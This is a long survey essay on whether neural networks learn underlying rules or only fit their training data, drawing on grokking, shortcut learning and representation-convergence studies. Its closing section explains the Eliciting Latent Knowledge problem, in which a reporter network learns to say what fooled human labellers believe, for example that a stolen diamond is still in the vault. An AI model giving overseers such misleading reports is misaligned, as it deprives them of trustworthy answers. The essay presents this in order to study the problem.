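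Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give a more cautious version in *You Are What You Eat*. They think networks learn algorithms because the world has algorithmic structure, but they expect these algorithms to behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb.

### Grokking

The clearest example of a network finding a rule comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 plus 50 is 37. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

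The network soon memorised the answers to all the training pairs, but it did no better than chance on the other pairs. Its training loss was already close to the minimum, yet much later its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent within a few thousand steps. Power and colleagues had first reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

The parameters showed what had changed. The network had come to represent each number as a position on several circles, using sines and cosines. For a circle that number *a* goes round *k* times as it runs from 0 to 113, the position is the pair cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113). The middle of the network combined the positions of the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as:

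cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

This amounts to adding two angles. To choose an answer, the network in effect gave each candidate *c* a score equal to the sum, over a few values of *k*, of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

For 100 plus 50, every term is 1 when *c* is 37. The circle for *k* = 1 barely separates 37 from the neighbouring answer 38, which scores 0.998. But at *k* = 40, 38 scores −0.61, so a few circles together single out the right answer. Tests that disabled parts of the network confirmed that it was using this method.

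Both the memorised answers and the trigonometric method fit the training pairs, so the pairs alone cannot explain why the model switched from the first to the second. Much of the reason is weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter a little at each training step and so penalises solutions that need large ones. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than storing thousands of answers does, so training favoured the rule partly because people had chosen to use weight decay.

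Grokking shows that a network can learn an exact rule from a sample without being given the rule. It doesn't show that networks can recover a rule from faulty data, because the addition table contained no mistakes. An empiricist could also describe the result as an excellent fit to the source, since the unseen pairs came from the same table as the training pairs.

Longer training does not always lead toward the rule. In an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, described by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, transformers learned to continue sets of examples generated by linear equations. The networks first approached a solution that worked for new equations, then moved to one that memorised the equations they had seen.

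### Function approximation

In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024), the programmer Zack Davis prefers to think of a neural network as a very flexible curve. Training adjusts the curve until it passes close to the examples, and people then read off its values at other points. The long name in the title is Davis's joke replacement for "deep neural network", meant to avoid associations with brains and trained animals.

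Davis sums this up as "the model is the dataset". If a network surprises its developers, they should examine its training data more closely. A system that learns which actions increase a bank balance will learn to commit fraud if fraud increases the balance. Such a system has fit its examples well, but its developers chose the wrong function to approximate.

This account overlaps with program search, though it seems like the opposite. Davis attributes the success of very large networks to their ability to express algorithmically simpler functions that still fit the examples, so both accounts rely on simplicity. In 2024 a reader replied to Davis that nobody has a measure of simplicity that predicts which functions gradient descent finds.

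Without a measure of simplicity, the reply argues, neither theory predicts anything about new inputs, because for any choice of answers on those inputs, some function gives them and still fits the old examples. Possible measures include the size of the smallest circuit that computes a function and the function's sensitivity to noise. The reply tests the idea of simplicity on sparse parity and protein folding.

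In sparse parity, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and only a few fixed positions matter. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. If positions 1, 3 and 9 matter, the string 101000001 has a 1 in all three, which is an odd number, so the answer is 1. A tiny circuit can compute this rule, and anyone who knows the positions can state it in a sentence. If the examples contain no noise, linear algebra finds the positions quickly.

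But gradient descent has trouble finding the rule, because knowing only some of the positions that matter doesn't improve the guesses. Someone who knows that positions 1 and 3 matter, but not position 9, is still right only half the time. Small changes to a network that has found part of the rule hardly lower its loss, so training has almost no slope to follow. Finding the rule is then close to a blind search through sets of positions. With 100 positions, there are 161,700 sets of three and about 17 trillion sets of ten.

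The reply's claim that networks need exponential size to learn sparse parity seems too strong when the number of relevant positions is small and fixed, because the number of possible sets of relevant positions then grows only as a power of the string's length. The difficulty still rises steeply with each additional position, while the rule becomes only slightly longer.

Scientists spent decades looking for regularities that would predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, but found no short rule. Networks still learned to predict the shapes from noisy data. Any measure of simplicity that predicts what networks learn would have to rank protein folding as simpler than a one-sentence rule about three digits.

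Perhaps the measure should depend on the route to a solution as well as its length. A network that predicts part of a protein's shape correctly already has a lower loss than one that predicts none of it, so it can improve gradually. Dmitry makes a similar objection to Lucius's counting argument. Short functions may fill most of parameter space, but gradient descent can reach a solution only through a series of small improvements. Lucius agrees and calls the argument an oversimplified first version.

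This objection weakens the idealist reading without supporting memorisation. Training may well find rules, but they will be rules that can be learned gradually, whether or not they are the shortest or most accurate.

### Equal losses, different rules

The readings differ most clearly on inputs unlike anything in the training data. The idealist reading predicts that the model will still follow the rule, while the empiricist reading predicts that its accuracy will fall.

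Reizinger and colleagues point out that even a perfect test loss does not determine such behaviour. They trained a transformer on strings like "aabb", with some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. These strings follow two rules: the letters occur equally often, and an *a* never follows a *b*. The team then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule, and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of both letters.

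The training text never contains such openings, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model completes them. Even unlimited data would not determine these completions, so statisticians would call them non-identifiable.

The model kept the letters equal in 43.7 per cent of its completions, averaged over 20 training runs, whereas an untrained model never did. The team also trained two models with an additional loss that rewarded one for keeping the rule and the other for breaking it. All three models had the same minimal test loss, but their scores on the unfamiliar openings differed widely.

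Neither reading in its strong form predicts 43.7 per cent. Fitting the source alone would not lead a model to keep following one rule after the other has failed, so the result is evidence of an inductive bias toward the separate rule. But the bias was too weak to make the model follow that rule even half the time.

Almost nothing in real text has a probability of exactly zero, but Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for text that is only rare. In a simplified setting, they start with a model that can infer a new task from examples in its prompt. They then construct a second model that gets such prompts wrong, even though its probabilities are arbitrarily close to the first model's. Long prompts of this kind are so rare in the source that changing the answers to them barely affects the loss.

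Those models were built to differ, but Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that ordinary training runs also produce models that differ. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answer on every training string. One accepts a string with equally many opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The rules disagree on "())(", which has equally many of each bracket but is badly nested.

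All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the rules give different answers, most of them fell into clusters. Networks in one cluster counted brackets, and those in another checked the nesting. A third, smaller group judged unfamiliar strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. These networks could not have been using that shortcut on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training and had no visible effect until the inputs changed.

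The rule a network learned depended on its settings. Networks with one layer never learned to check nesting, while those with two or three layers sometimes did. Weight decay, which had helped produce the trigonometric rule in modular addition, pushed two-layer networks toward nesting and those with one or three layers toward counting. Even networks with identical settings could learn different rules because of their random starting points. If training favours the simplest rule, the simplest rule must therefore differ between networks.

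Li and colleagues found a similar split in 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions. A model that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb turns "The child who is tired can sing" into "Can the child who is tired sing?" One that moves the first auxiliary produces "Is the child who tired can sing?" Both rules fit all the training sentences, and some models learned one rule while some learned the other.

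Still, these models mostly followed recognisable rules. Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow from its internal activity on familiar inputs. So training had produced definite rules, but the examples and the loss had not determined which ones.

### When the shorter rule is a shortcut

A preference for short rules has a solid justification when new inputs resemble old ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out the standard argument. A wrong rule can fit many random examples only by luck, and there are at most 2^*k* rules with descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. If the true rule takes *k* bits to describe, a learner that chooses the shortest rule consistent with *n* examples has, with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

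error rate ≤ (*k* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*

With a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, the error rate is at most 0.7 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the examples, and the shortest rule can be badly wrong on other inputs.

Suppose a learner has to recognise strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and sees every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts just those two strings fits all the examples but wrongly rejects 000111. It may also be shorter than a rule that counts and compares the digits. If it is shorter, a learner that prefers simple rules will choose it over the intended one.

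Yang and colleagues tested this with nested calculations, such as doubling a number, squaring the result and adding one, keeping only the last digit. One transformer saw the whole worked solution so far, as language models usually do when they reason in writing. Another saw only the part it was working on. Both trained on the same calculations, with worked solutions no longer than 595 tokens.

| Length of the worked solution, compared with the training limit | Correct when the model sees everything | Correct when it sees only the current step |
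|---|---|---|
| Up to the limit | 99.6–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| Over 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The model that saw the full text did about as well as guessing among the ten possible last digits. It could have learned the intended rule, because Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer of similar size can ignore the irrelevant text. But the full text contains clues that work only in training, such as a value from an earlier step that happens to match the final answer. Hiding those clues made the model far more reliable.

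The result partly supports both readings. A network learned a procedure that worked on much longer problems than any in its training data, but it did so because its designers already knew which information the correct procedure needs and hid the rest from it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a further risk, in which the simple rule doesn't even fit the training data as well as the intended one. They use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learners such as neural networks, and apply it to a Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the parameters by how well it fits. Such a learner prefers the simpler solution as long as

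*n*/ln *n* < difference in complexity / difference in loss

where *n* is the number of examples. If the intended solution lowers the loss by 0.01 per example but its complexity score is 10 points higher, the learner prefers the simpler one until it has seen about 9,100 examples. Enough data eventually favours the more accurate solution. Gradient descent is not Bayesian, though Carroll and colleagues' networks moved from a simple solution to a complex one in much this way.

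An idealist could welcome this preference for simplicity when the simple solution is addition and the complex one is addition plus a list of mistakes. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are concerned about human values, where the intended solution has many exceptions and subtle distinctions. A simplified version of those values could persist through training because the exceptions are rare in the data.

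### Longer sums

Addition should be an easy test for the idealist reading, because longer numbers need the same rule as shorter ones. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, report that models trained to add numbers up to a certain length were almost perfect within that length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. They also examined six published methods for improving models' inductive bias for arithmetic. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some considerably, but none eliminated the collapse.

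A model could have learned the rule and still make slips in applying it, as people do with long sums, but its accuracy would then decline gradually with length. A model that gets each digit right 99.9 per cent of the time should get about 98 per cent of 20-digit answers right and 96 per cent of 40-digit ones. A sudden collapse in accuracy just past the training lengths suggests that these models had learned a method tied to those lengths.

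Barman and colleagues connect the collapse to Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus, and conclude that success on any finite set of new problems cannot establish that a model has learned a rule. But the puzzle gives no reason to expect wrong answers, let alone at a particular length. The collapse results from these models and how they were trained, and other training can change it, as some of the six methods did.

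Their practical proposal, which doesn't depend on Kripke, is to ask a model to turn a word problem into a general formula and then, separately, to apply the formula to new numbers. This can show whether a wrong answer comes from failing to find the rule or failing to apply it.

### Whether messy tasks have one solution

Modular addition has one correct answer for every pair of numbers, but most of what people want from language models is less well defined. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue by Davis, the characters argue about whether the lesson of grokking applies to such tasks. Simplicia, the optimist, points out that the training pairs were enough to determine the intended function, even though far more functions fit those pairs and fail elsewhere. She sees no reason why examples of good behaviour could not determine good behaviour in the same way.

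Doomimir, the pessimist, disagrees. He accepts that a network trained on a mathematical problem with a consistent solution will find that solution, but says messier tasks have no unique one. He argues that whatever training finds for those tasks will work on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones, especially if a powerful system searches for inputs that exploit its flaws.

Even for modular addition, networks do not all learn the same method. Simplicia describes a slightly different network that also placed the numbers on a circle, but used the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and 11 and 7 also give 6 because the count restarts after 12. The midpoints of all these pairs lie on the line from 3 to 9, so the line determines the sum. Numbers on opposite sides of the clock have their midpoint at the centre, where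 the lines for all the sums cross, so the network used a second circle to tell those cases apart.

The two networks computed the same function by different methods. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct sums, but it would matter if a later change in the inputs affected only one of the methods.

Simplicia's best evidence about messy tasks is that networks already write fluent English and produce realistic pictures, although almost no possible program does either. She also mentions that different vector representations of English words have closely related structures. Doomimir replies that fluency on familiar material was never in doubt. The experiments with brackets and questions support him on this point, since even those tidy tasks had several solutions when the examples didn't distinguish between the possible rules.

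They don't support his stronger claim that messy tasks must go wrong. A task can have many exceptions and still come with examples that rule out the likely mistakes. If the exercise book includes long sums, short sums and plenty of carrying, it leaves very little room for a rule other than addition. Whether a body of text rules out the likely mistakes about honesty or kindness depends on which alternatives are easy for a network to learn, and no measure of simplicity yet predicts that.

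The dialogue eventually discusses an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and when the designers moved it, the agent still ran to the right. Simplicia calls this unsurprising, because training had not distinguished going right from going to the coin. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure. Putting the coin in random places in about two per cent of the training levels was enough to correct the agent, but the designers first had to notice that their examples fit two rules.

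## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same place

In 2023, after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, jbetker observed that nearly every model with enough parameters seemed to reach the same result when trained long enough on the same dataset, whatever its design. Image generators with quite different architectures produced the same pictures. jbetker took this to mean that the models were approximating their datasets very closely, including incidental patterns such as which photographs people tend to take.

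Agreement between models that share a dataset is weak evidence for a hidden ideal. An idealist could argue that if learners that work in different ways keep reaching the same result, there may be only one to reach. But two perfect models of the Mercury corpus would both give "year" a probability of 80 per cent because they fit the same data, much as thermometers miscalibrated at the same factory agree on the wrong temperature.

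### The same text, different random seeds

Even models trained on the same text agree less than jbetker's remark suggests. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the parameters' starting values. The runs come from Pythia, a family of open language models, with five runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The paper reports the average KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of different runs over a sample of 4,662 tokens.

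Training went through four phases. For about the first 16 steps, every run gave all tokens nearly equal probability, so the runs were alike only because none had learned anything. By step 256 they had become much more alike, because each had learned how common each word is but did not yet use context. Then the runs began to use context, and until about step 2,000 they became much less alike. After that they slowly became more alike again, starting around when the models got better at using earlier parts of a text.

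Larger models came back together faster. The smallest never really did, and finished about as far apart as they had started.

The loss fell throughout, even while the runs were diverging. This can happen because two runs can each get closer to the source while moving apart from each other. Suppose two runs start by giving "year" a probability of 50 per cent, and later one gives it 70 per cent and the other 90. Each is now closer to the writers' 80 per cent. Divergence from the source has dropped from 0.28 bits to 0.04 for the first run and 0.06 for the second, but the divergence between the two runs has risen from zero to about 0.2 bits.

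By the end of training, the runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they differed more than untrained models do. Much factual knowledge depends on names and other rare words, so the runs differed most where agreement would best support the idealist view. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that larger ones would agree better. That would fit jbetker's claim about models with enough parameters.

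### One world behind pictures and text

Comparing models trained on different kinds of data is a more demanding test. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph and its caption are both traces of the same scene, like the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave. A network that learned enough from either would come to represent the scene.

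"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons that separately trained models might converge. Fewer representations work well for a hundred tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks leaves fewer representations to choose from. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, and a bias toward simple solutions could lead them to the same one.

Their mathematical argument starts with a world made of separate events, each of which can produce a picture or a piece of text. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together from those drawn at random. It does this by giving each observation a vector, so that the inner product of two vectors serves as their similarity. Up to a constant, the best possible similarity is the pair's pointwise mutual information:

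similarity of *a* and *b* = log [P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

If rain and umbrellas each appear a tenth of the time and appear together a twentieth of the time, they coincide five times as often as they would by chance. Their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and that no two events share a picture or a caption. Any two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do their captions. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only captions will therefore end up with the same table of similarities, called a kernel.

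Huh and colleagues counted how often different colours appear within a few pixels of each other in small photographs, and used the counts to arrange the colours in space. The result roughly matched how language models arrange colour words, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

But the one-to-one assumption rules out mistakes. When describing Mercury's rotation, some writers put "day" and others put "year", so no fixed function from events to text could have produced the corpus. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only when observations lose no information and contain no randomness. They suggest that in other cases, the amount of information the two kinds of data share will limit how closely the models agree. That extension is sensible, but the proof still doesn't show whether training removes errors.

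"Reality" in the proof also means less than the name suggests. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. On that interpretation, models converge on something close to a source distribution shared by several media. Huh and colleagues also expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, which an empiricist would expect too.

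Gyges defends a much stronger version in the blog post *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that any system that takes in enough information about enough things will approach one complete and maximally correct representation. One of the original authors had said that the name was not meant to advocate wholesale Platonism.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare two models by which items each one places close together. They cannot compare the models' vectors directly, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of them. For every item, they find the *k* nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the share that the two models have in common. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of these shares over all items.

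In this invented example with five items and *k* = 2, the vision model processes photographs of the items and the language model processes their captions.

| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Tennis ball, apple | Apple, juice | 1/2 |
| Apple | Orange, tennis ball | Orange, juice | 1/2 |
| Juice | Orange, apple | Orange, apple | 1 |
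| Tennis ball | Orange, apple | Racket, orange | 1/2 |
| Racket | Tennis ball, orange | Tennis ball, juice | 1/2 |

The score is the average of the last column, 0.6. This is only 0.1 above what two unrelated models would score on average, because each model's two nearest neighbours come from only four candidates. In general, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* items.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and *k* = 10. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models. The highest scores reached about 0.16, which means the two models shared, on average, between one and two of the ten nearest neighbours. This is about 16 times the chance level of 0.01, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a major difference.

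Several other results fit their hypothesis. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. Language models whose representations were more similar to a vision model's also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. This similarity increased when the researchers used longer, more detailed captions, as expected if missing information had been limiting it.

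### How size inflates the scores

Other measures compare all the similarities between items, not just the nearest neighbours. One of the most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), centres the two models' full tables of similarities and calculates how close they are to proportional, from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours partly because they doubted that the exact similarity a model assigns to, say, an orange and Bill Gates matters much.

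*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models can get higher scores without agreeing more. One cause is width, the number of coordinates in each vector. In a space with far more dimensions than there are items, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Each item then resembles itself and hardly anything else, so the two models' similarity tables look alike even if the vectors are pure noise. For 1,024 items, two sets of random vectors have a CKA of about 0.5 with 1,024 coordinates and about 0.89 with 8,192. The effect is smaller for real representations, which are less spread out than random vectors. The nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level doesn't depend on width.

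The other cause is the models' depth. Nobody knows which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so researchers usually try every pair and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs to try, which raises the highest score expected by chance. Two 30-layer models have 900 pairs, compared with 100 for two 10-layer models.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each image goes with the wrong one, and calculating the score again. They repeat this many times, taking the highest score over all layer pairs each time. The threshold is a value that shuffled data exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. Then:

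calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Any score below the threshold counts as zero, and perfect agreement still scores 1.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same images and captions as Huh and colleagues. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed at about 0.85. Further tests suggested that the models agreed on which items were close, but not on how close they were. Comparisons between video and language models gave a similar result.

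Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Aristotle's work on relations. It states that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, since models that agreed on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours. They add that a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence does not prove that models don't converge globally.

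### The problem of the best layer

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, depending on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer where the two models agree.

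Suppose a small language model's best raw score is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, while a larger model's best is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the larger model now scores lower than the small one. If the larger model's best match came from a layer with a chance level of only 0.20, most of that correction was unwarranted.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The trend in the table is the average rank correlation between CKA and model size. It is 1 if CKA rises with every increase in size and −1 if it always falls.

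| Family | Trend in the raw score | Trend after calibrating the best-layer score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept the same direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

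Their case also has weak points. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. They had recorded a prediction that the LLaMA-1 trend would persist if they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score, but doing so reversed the trend to −0.88.

Huh and colleagues trim extreme values from the vectors before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues left out this trimming as a check, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the nearest-neighbour score. The main evidence for convergence in any form is that agreement grows with model size, and this result can depend on a small technical choice.

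### Which items are close, and how close

The number of items compared also affects how much the models agree. Koepke and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with photographs of cars. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the same other car. In a very large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Each match is closer by that model's measure of similarity, but the two models no longer pick the same car.

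Shi and colleagues measured the effect by enlarging a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384 while keeping *k* at 10. The typical score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. They attribute at least part of this drop to a change in what the score measures, because ten neighbours make up 4 per cent of the small set but only 0.06 per cent of the large one. The score expected by chance fell faster, so agreement relative to chance rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

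Pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds barely lost any agreement as the set grew. Pairs of vision models lost some, and vision–language pairs lost most. So the models trained on the same text agreed on fine distinctions, while the vision–language pairs, trained on different kinds of data about the same world, agreed on coarse ones. This slightly favours the empiricist reading. But the difference could also arise because the Pythia models shared a design and a training method, and because a caption leaves out much of what is in a picture.

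*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the difference between local and global measures is the important one. Nearest-neighbour scores ignore distances and CKA depends on them, so the two differ in more than being local or global. The paper therefore tests a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items without loops. The share of links that two models' trees had in common also rose with model size, and across the 204 pairs of models its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968.

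They then required the distances to match as well. At one setting, a link whose length differed by 10 per cent between the models counted as 0.39 of a match. That setting cut the local and global scores to between 35 and 39 per cent of their former values, and one ten times stricter cut them to below 6 per cent. Stricter matching necessarily lowers the scores, but it also flattened their growth with model size.

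The result about distances seems secure, but the one about global structure is less so. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These made up about 88 per cent of the links the models shared, so the tree mostly measures local agreement again.

These tests can be ranked by strength. Models that agree on every distance must also agree on which distances are longer, and models that agree on which are longer must have the same neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse. The proof by Huh and colleagues predicts agreement on every distance, but their evidence is for agreement on neighbours, which is much weaker.

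Differences in training alone can produce this pattern. Shi and colleagues analysed two learners trained on the same pairs of observations with different loss functions. With enough data, both learn the same order of distances, but the distances themselves still differ. In simulations, none of the 96 pairs of learners had matching orders after 270 million examples, but 94 did after about 17 billion.

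The second model was a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. However much data it had, separate runs always produced different distances unless the researchers used weight decay or a similar technique, even though all the runs could reconstruct the data equally well. jbetker's claim that only the dataset matters may therefore be roughly true of models' outputs, but it is too strong for their internal representations.

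### Shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why models would agree on neighbours but not on distances. They treat the vector for each object as a weighted sum of vectors for its attributes, plus noise. The vector for "banana" might combine those for "fruit", "yellow" and "curved". Two objects that share many attributes are then neighbours in any good model. But each model can give the attributes different weights and directions, so the distances vary.

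A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Vectors rewritten this way often agreed across models better than the originals did. Subtracting each model's average vector also improved agreement, apparently because it removed some of that model's peculiarities.

Language models and text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for searching, agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The noise seemed to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that appears a hundred times as often should have a tenth of the noise. The Pythia runs also disagreed more about rare words. The error in an estimate of a fixed quantity normally shrinks at the same rate as the sample grows.

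The quantity could still be a fact about text. Writers seldom call bananas yellow, so more data might only make language models agree that "yellow" is a weak attribute of bananas. More data would also make them agree more on a false attribute that most writers give to Mercury.

### What the models agree about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that no amount of agreement between models can show what they represent. They draw on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in poor light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the second case is an error. But if a state represents whatever it occurs with, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person has made no error.

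Agreement scores have the same limitation. Two models that both place Mercury near Venus get the same score whether they do so because both planets are small, rocky and close to the sun or because writers usually list them one after the other.

In one family of theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. An animal's states get their functions from evolution. Landau and Keren prefer a version by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which states can also get their functions from learning, and they recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a representation. This proposal may support the empiricist more than they suggest. If a state in a pretrained model exists because it helped predict what people write, it seems to have the function of tracking what people write, and only sometimes the things they write about, such as planets.

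*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models grow more alike but argues that their representations cannot converge on a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation. This objection seems to be about wording. The proof by Huh and colleagues describes convergence on a table of similarities determined by the distribution of events, and two representations can have the same table.

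Landau and Keren's conclusion is harder to avoid: the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Gyges considers a related possibility, that people have passed their own biases on to all the models, and finds it unlikely because vision models trained without captions still agree with language models. Gyges also notes that the agreement is far too strong to be a coincidence, which rules out the idea that the models have nothing in common. But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so the agreement doesn't show that the models' common source is the world rather than those choices.

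### Separating a shared world from shared data

Comparing models with human brains provides a partly independent check, since brains don't learn from the models' training data, although people wrote that data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans, mostly by using a model's vectors to predict brain activity. It concludes that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, because larger models generally predicted the scans better. But when one study corrected for the performance of untrained models of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another found that 100 million words of training gave nearly as good a match as billions.

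A cleaner experiment would vary the world and the errors in describing it separately. Researchers could invent two small worlds, like the one Abreu and colleagues invented for their simulated experts, and have two groups of simulated writers, each with its own habitual errors, describe both. They would then train models of several sizes on each of the four resulting bodies of text.

If a shared world causes convergence, models of the same world should become more alike as they grow, even on subjects where the two groups make different mistakes. The similarities they learn should also approach the true ones, which the researchers know because they invented the world. If shared data causes it, the models should stay as different as the statistics of their texts, and models trained on the same group's text should share that group's distortions. Before training, the researchers would need to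 measure how similar the texts are, because two descriptions of one world will overlap a good deal even if both contain errors.

Nobody in this debate appears to have run such an experiment. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi that varied the data. It used a simple linear layer to join part of a network trained on photographs of objects to part of one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still worked. But people had taken both sets of photographs, probably with similar habits. Krestnikov's tests with a true and a false rule come closer in one respect, since both rules were known. But Krestnikov compared the models' answers and did not measure whether separately trained models represented the problems in the same way.

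## What a model learns from a teacher who is sometimes wrong

A model could represent the length of Mercury's day correctly and still answer "year" when asked whether the planet's day or year is longer. If the people who label its training answers share the popular belief that the year is longer, "year" gives the model a lower loss. An accurate representation supports the view that training approximates a hidden ideal only if training also leads the model to use that representation when answering.

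### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the vault's machinery. People judge which forecasts look good, and a computer carries out the sequence with the best-looking forecast. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. A sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the forecast would look perfect.

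Since the predictor forecasts the video correctly, its internal state presumably contains the information that a picture is blocking the camera. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They want to train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch the videos and supply the training answers.

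This training could produce a direct translator, which turns the predictor's information about the room into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would answer. When a picture blocks the camera, the translator outputs "no" and the simulator outputs "yes".

Suppose people label a thousand videos and camera tricks fool them in twenty. The translator contradicts those twenty labels, while the simulator matches all thousand, so the simulator has the lower loss. If people had labelled every video correctly, the two reporters would have had the same loss, so the labels still wouldn't have favoured the translator.

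Inductive bias then determines whether the model learns to translate the predictor's state into an answer or to imitate a person's guess, and a preference for simple rules could favour either. If the predictor represents objects much as people do, translating its state takes little computation. If it represents the room atom by atom, finding a diamond among the atoms may take more computation than imitating a person's guess.

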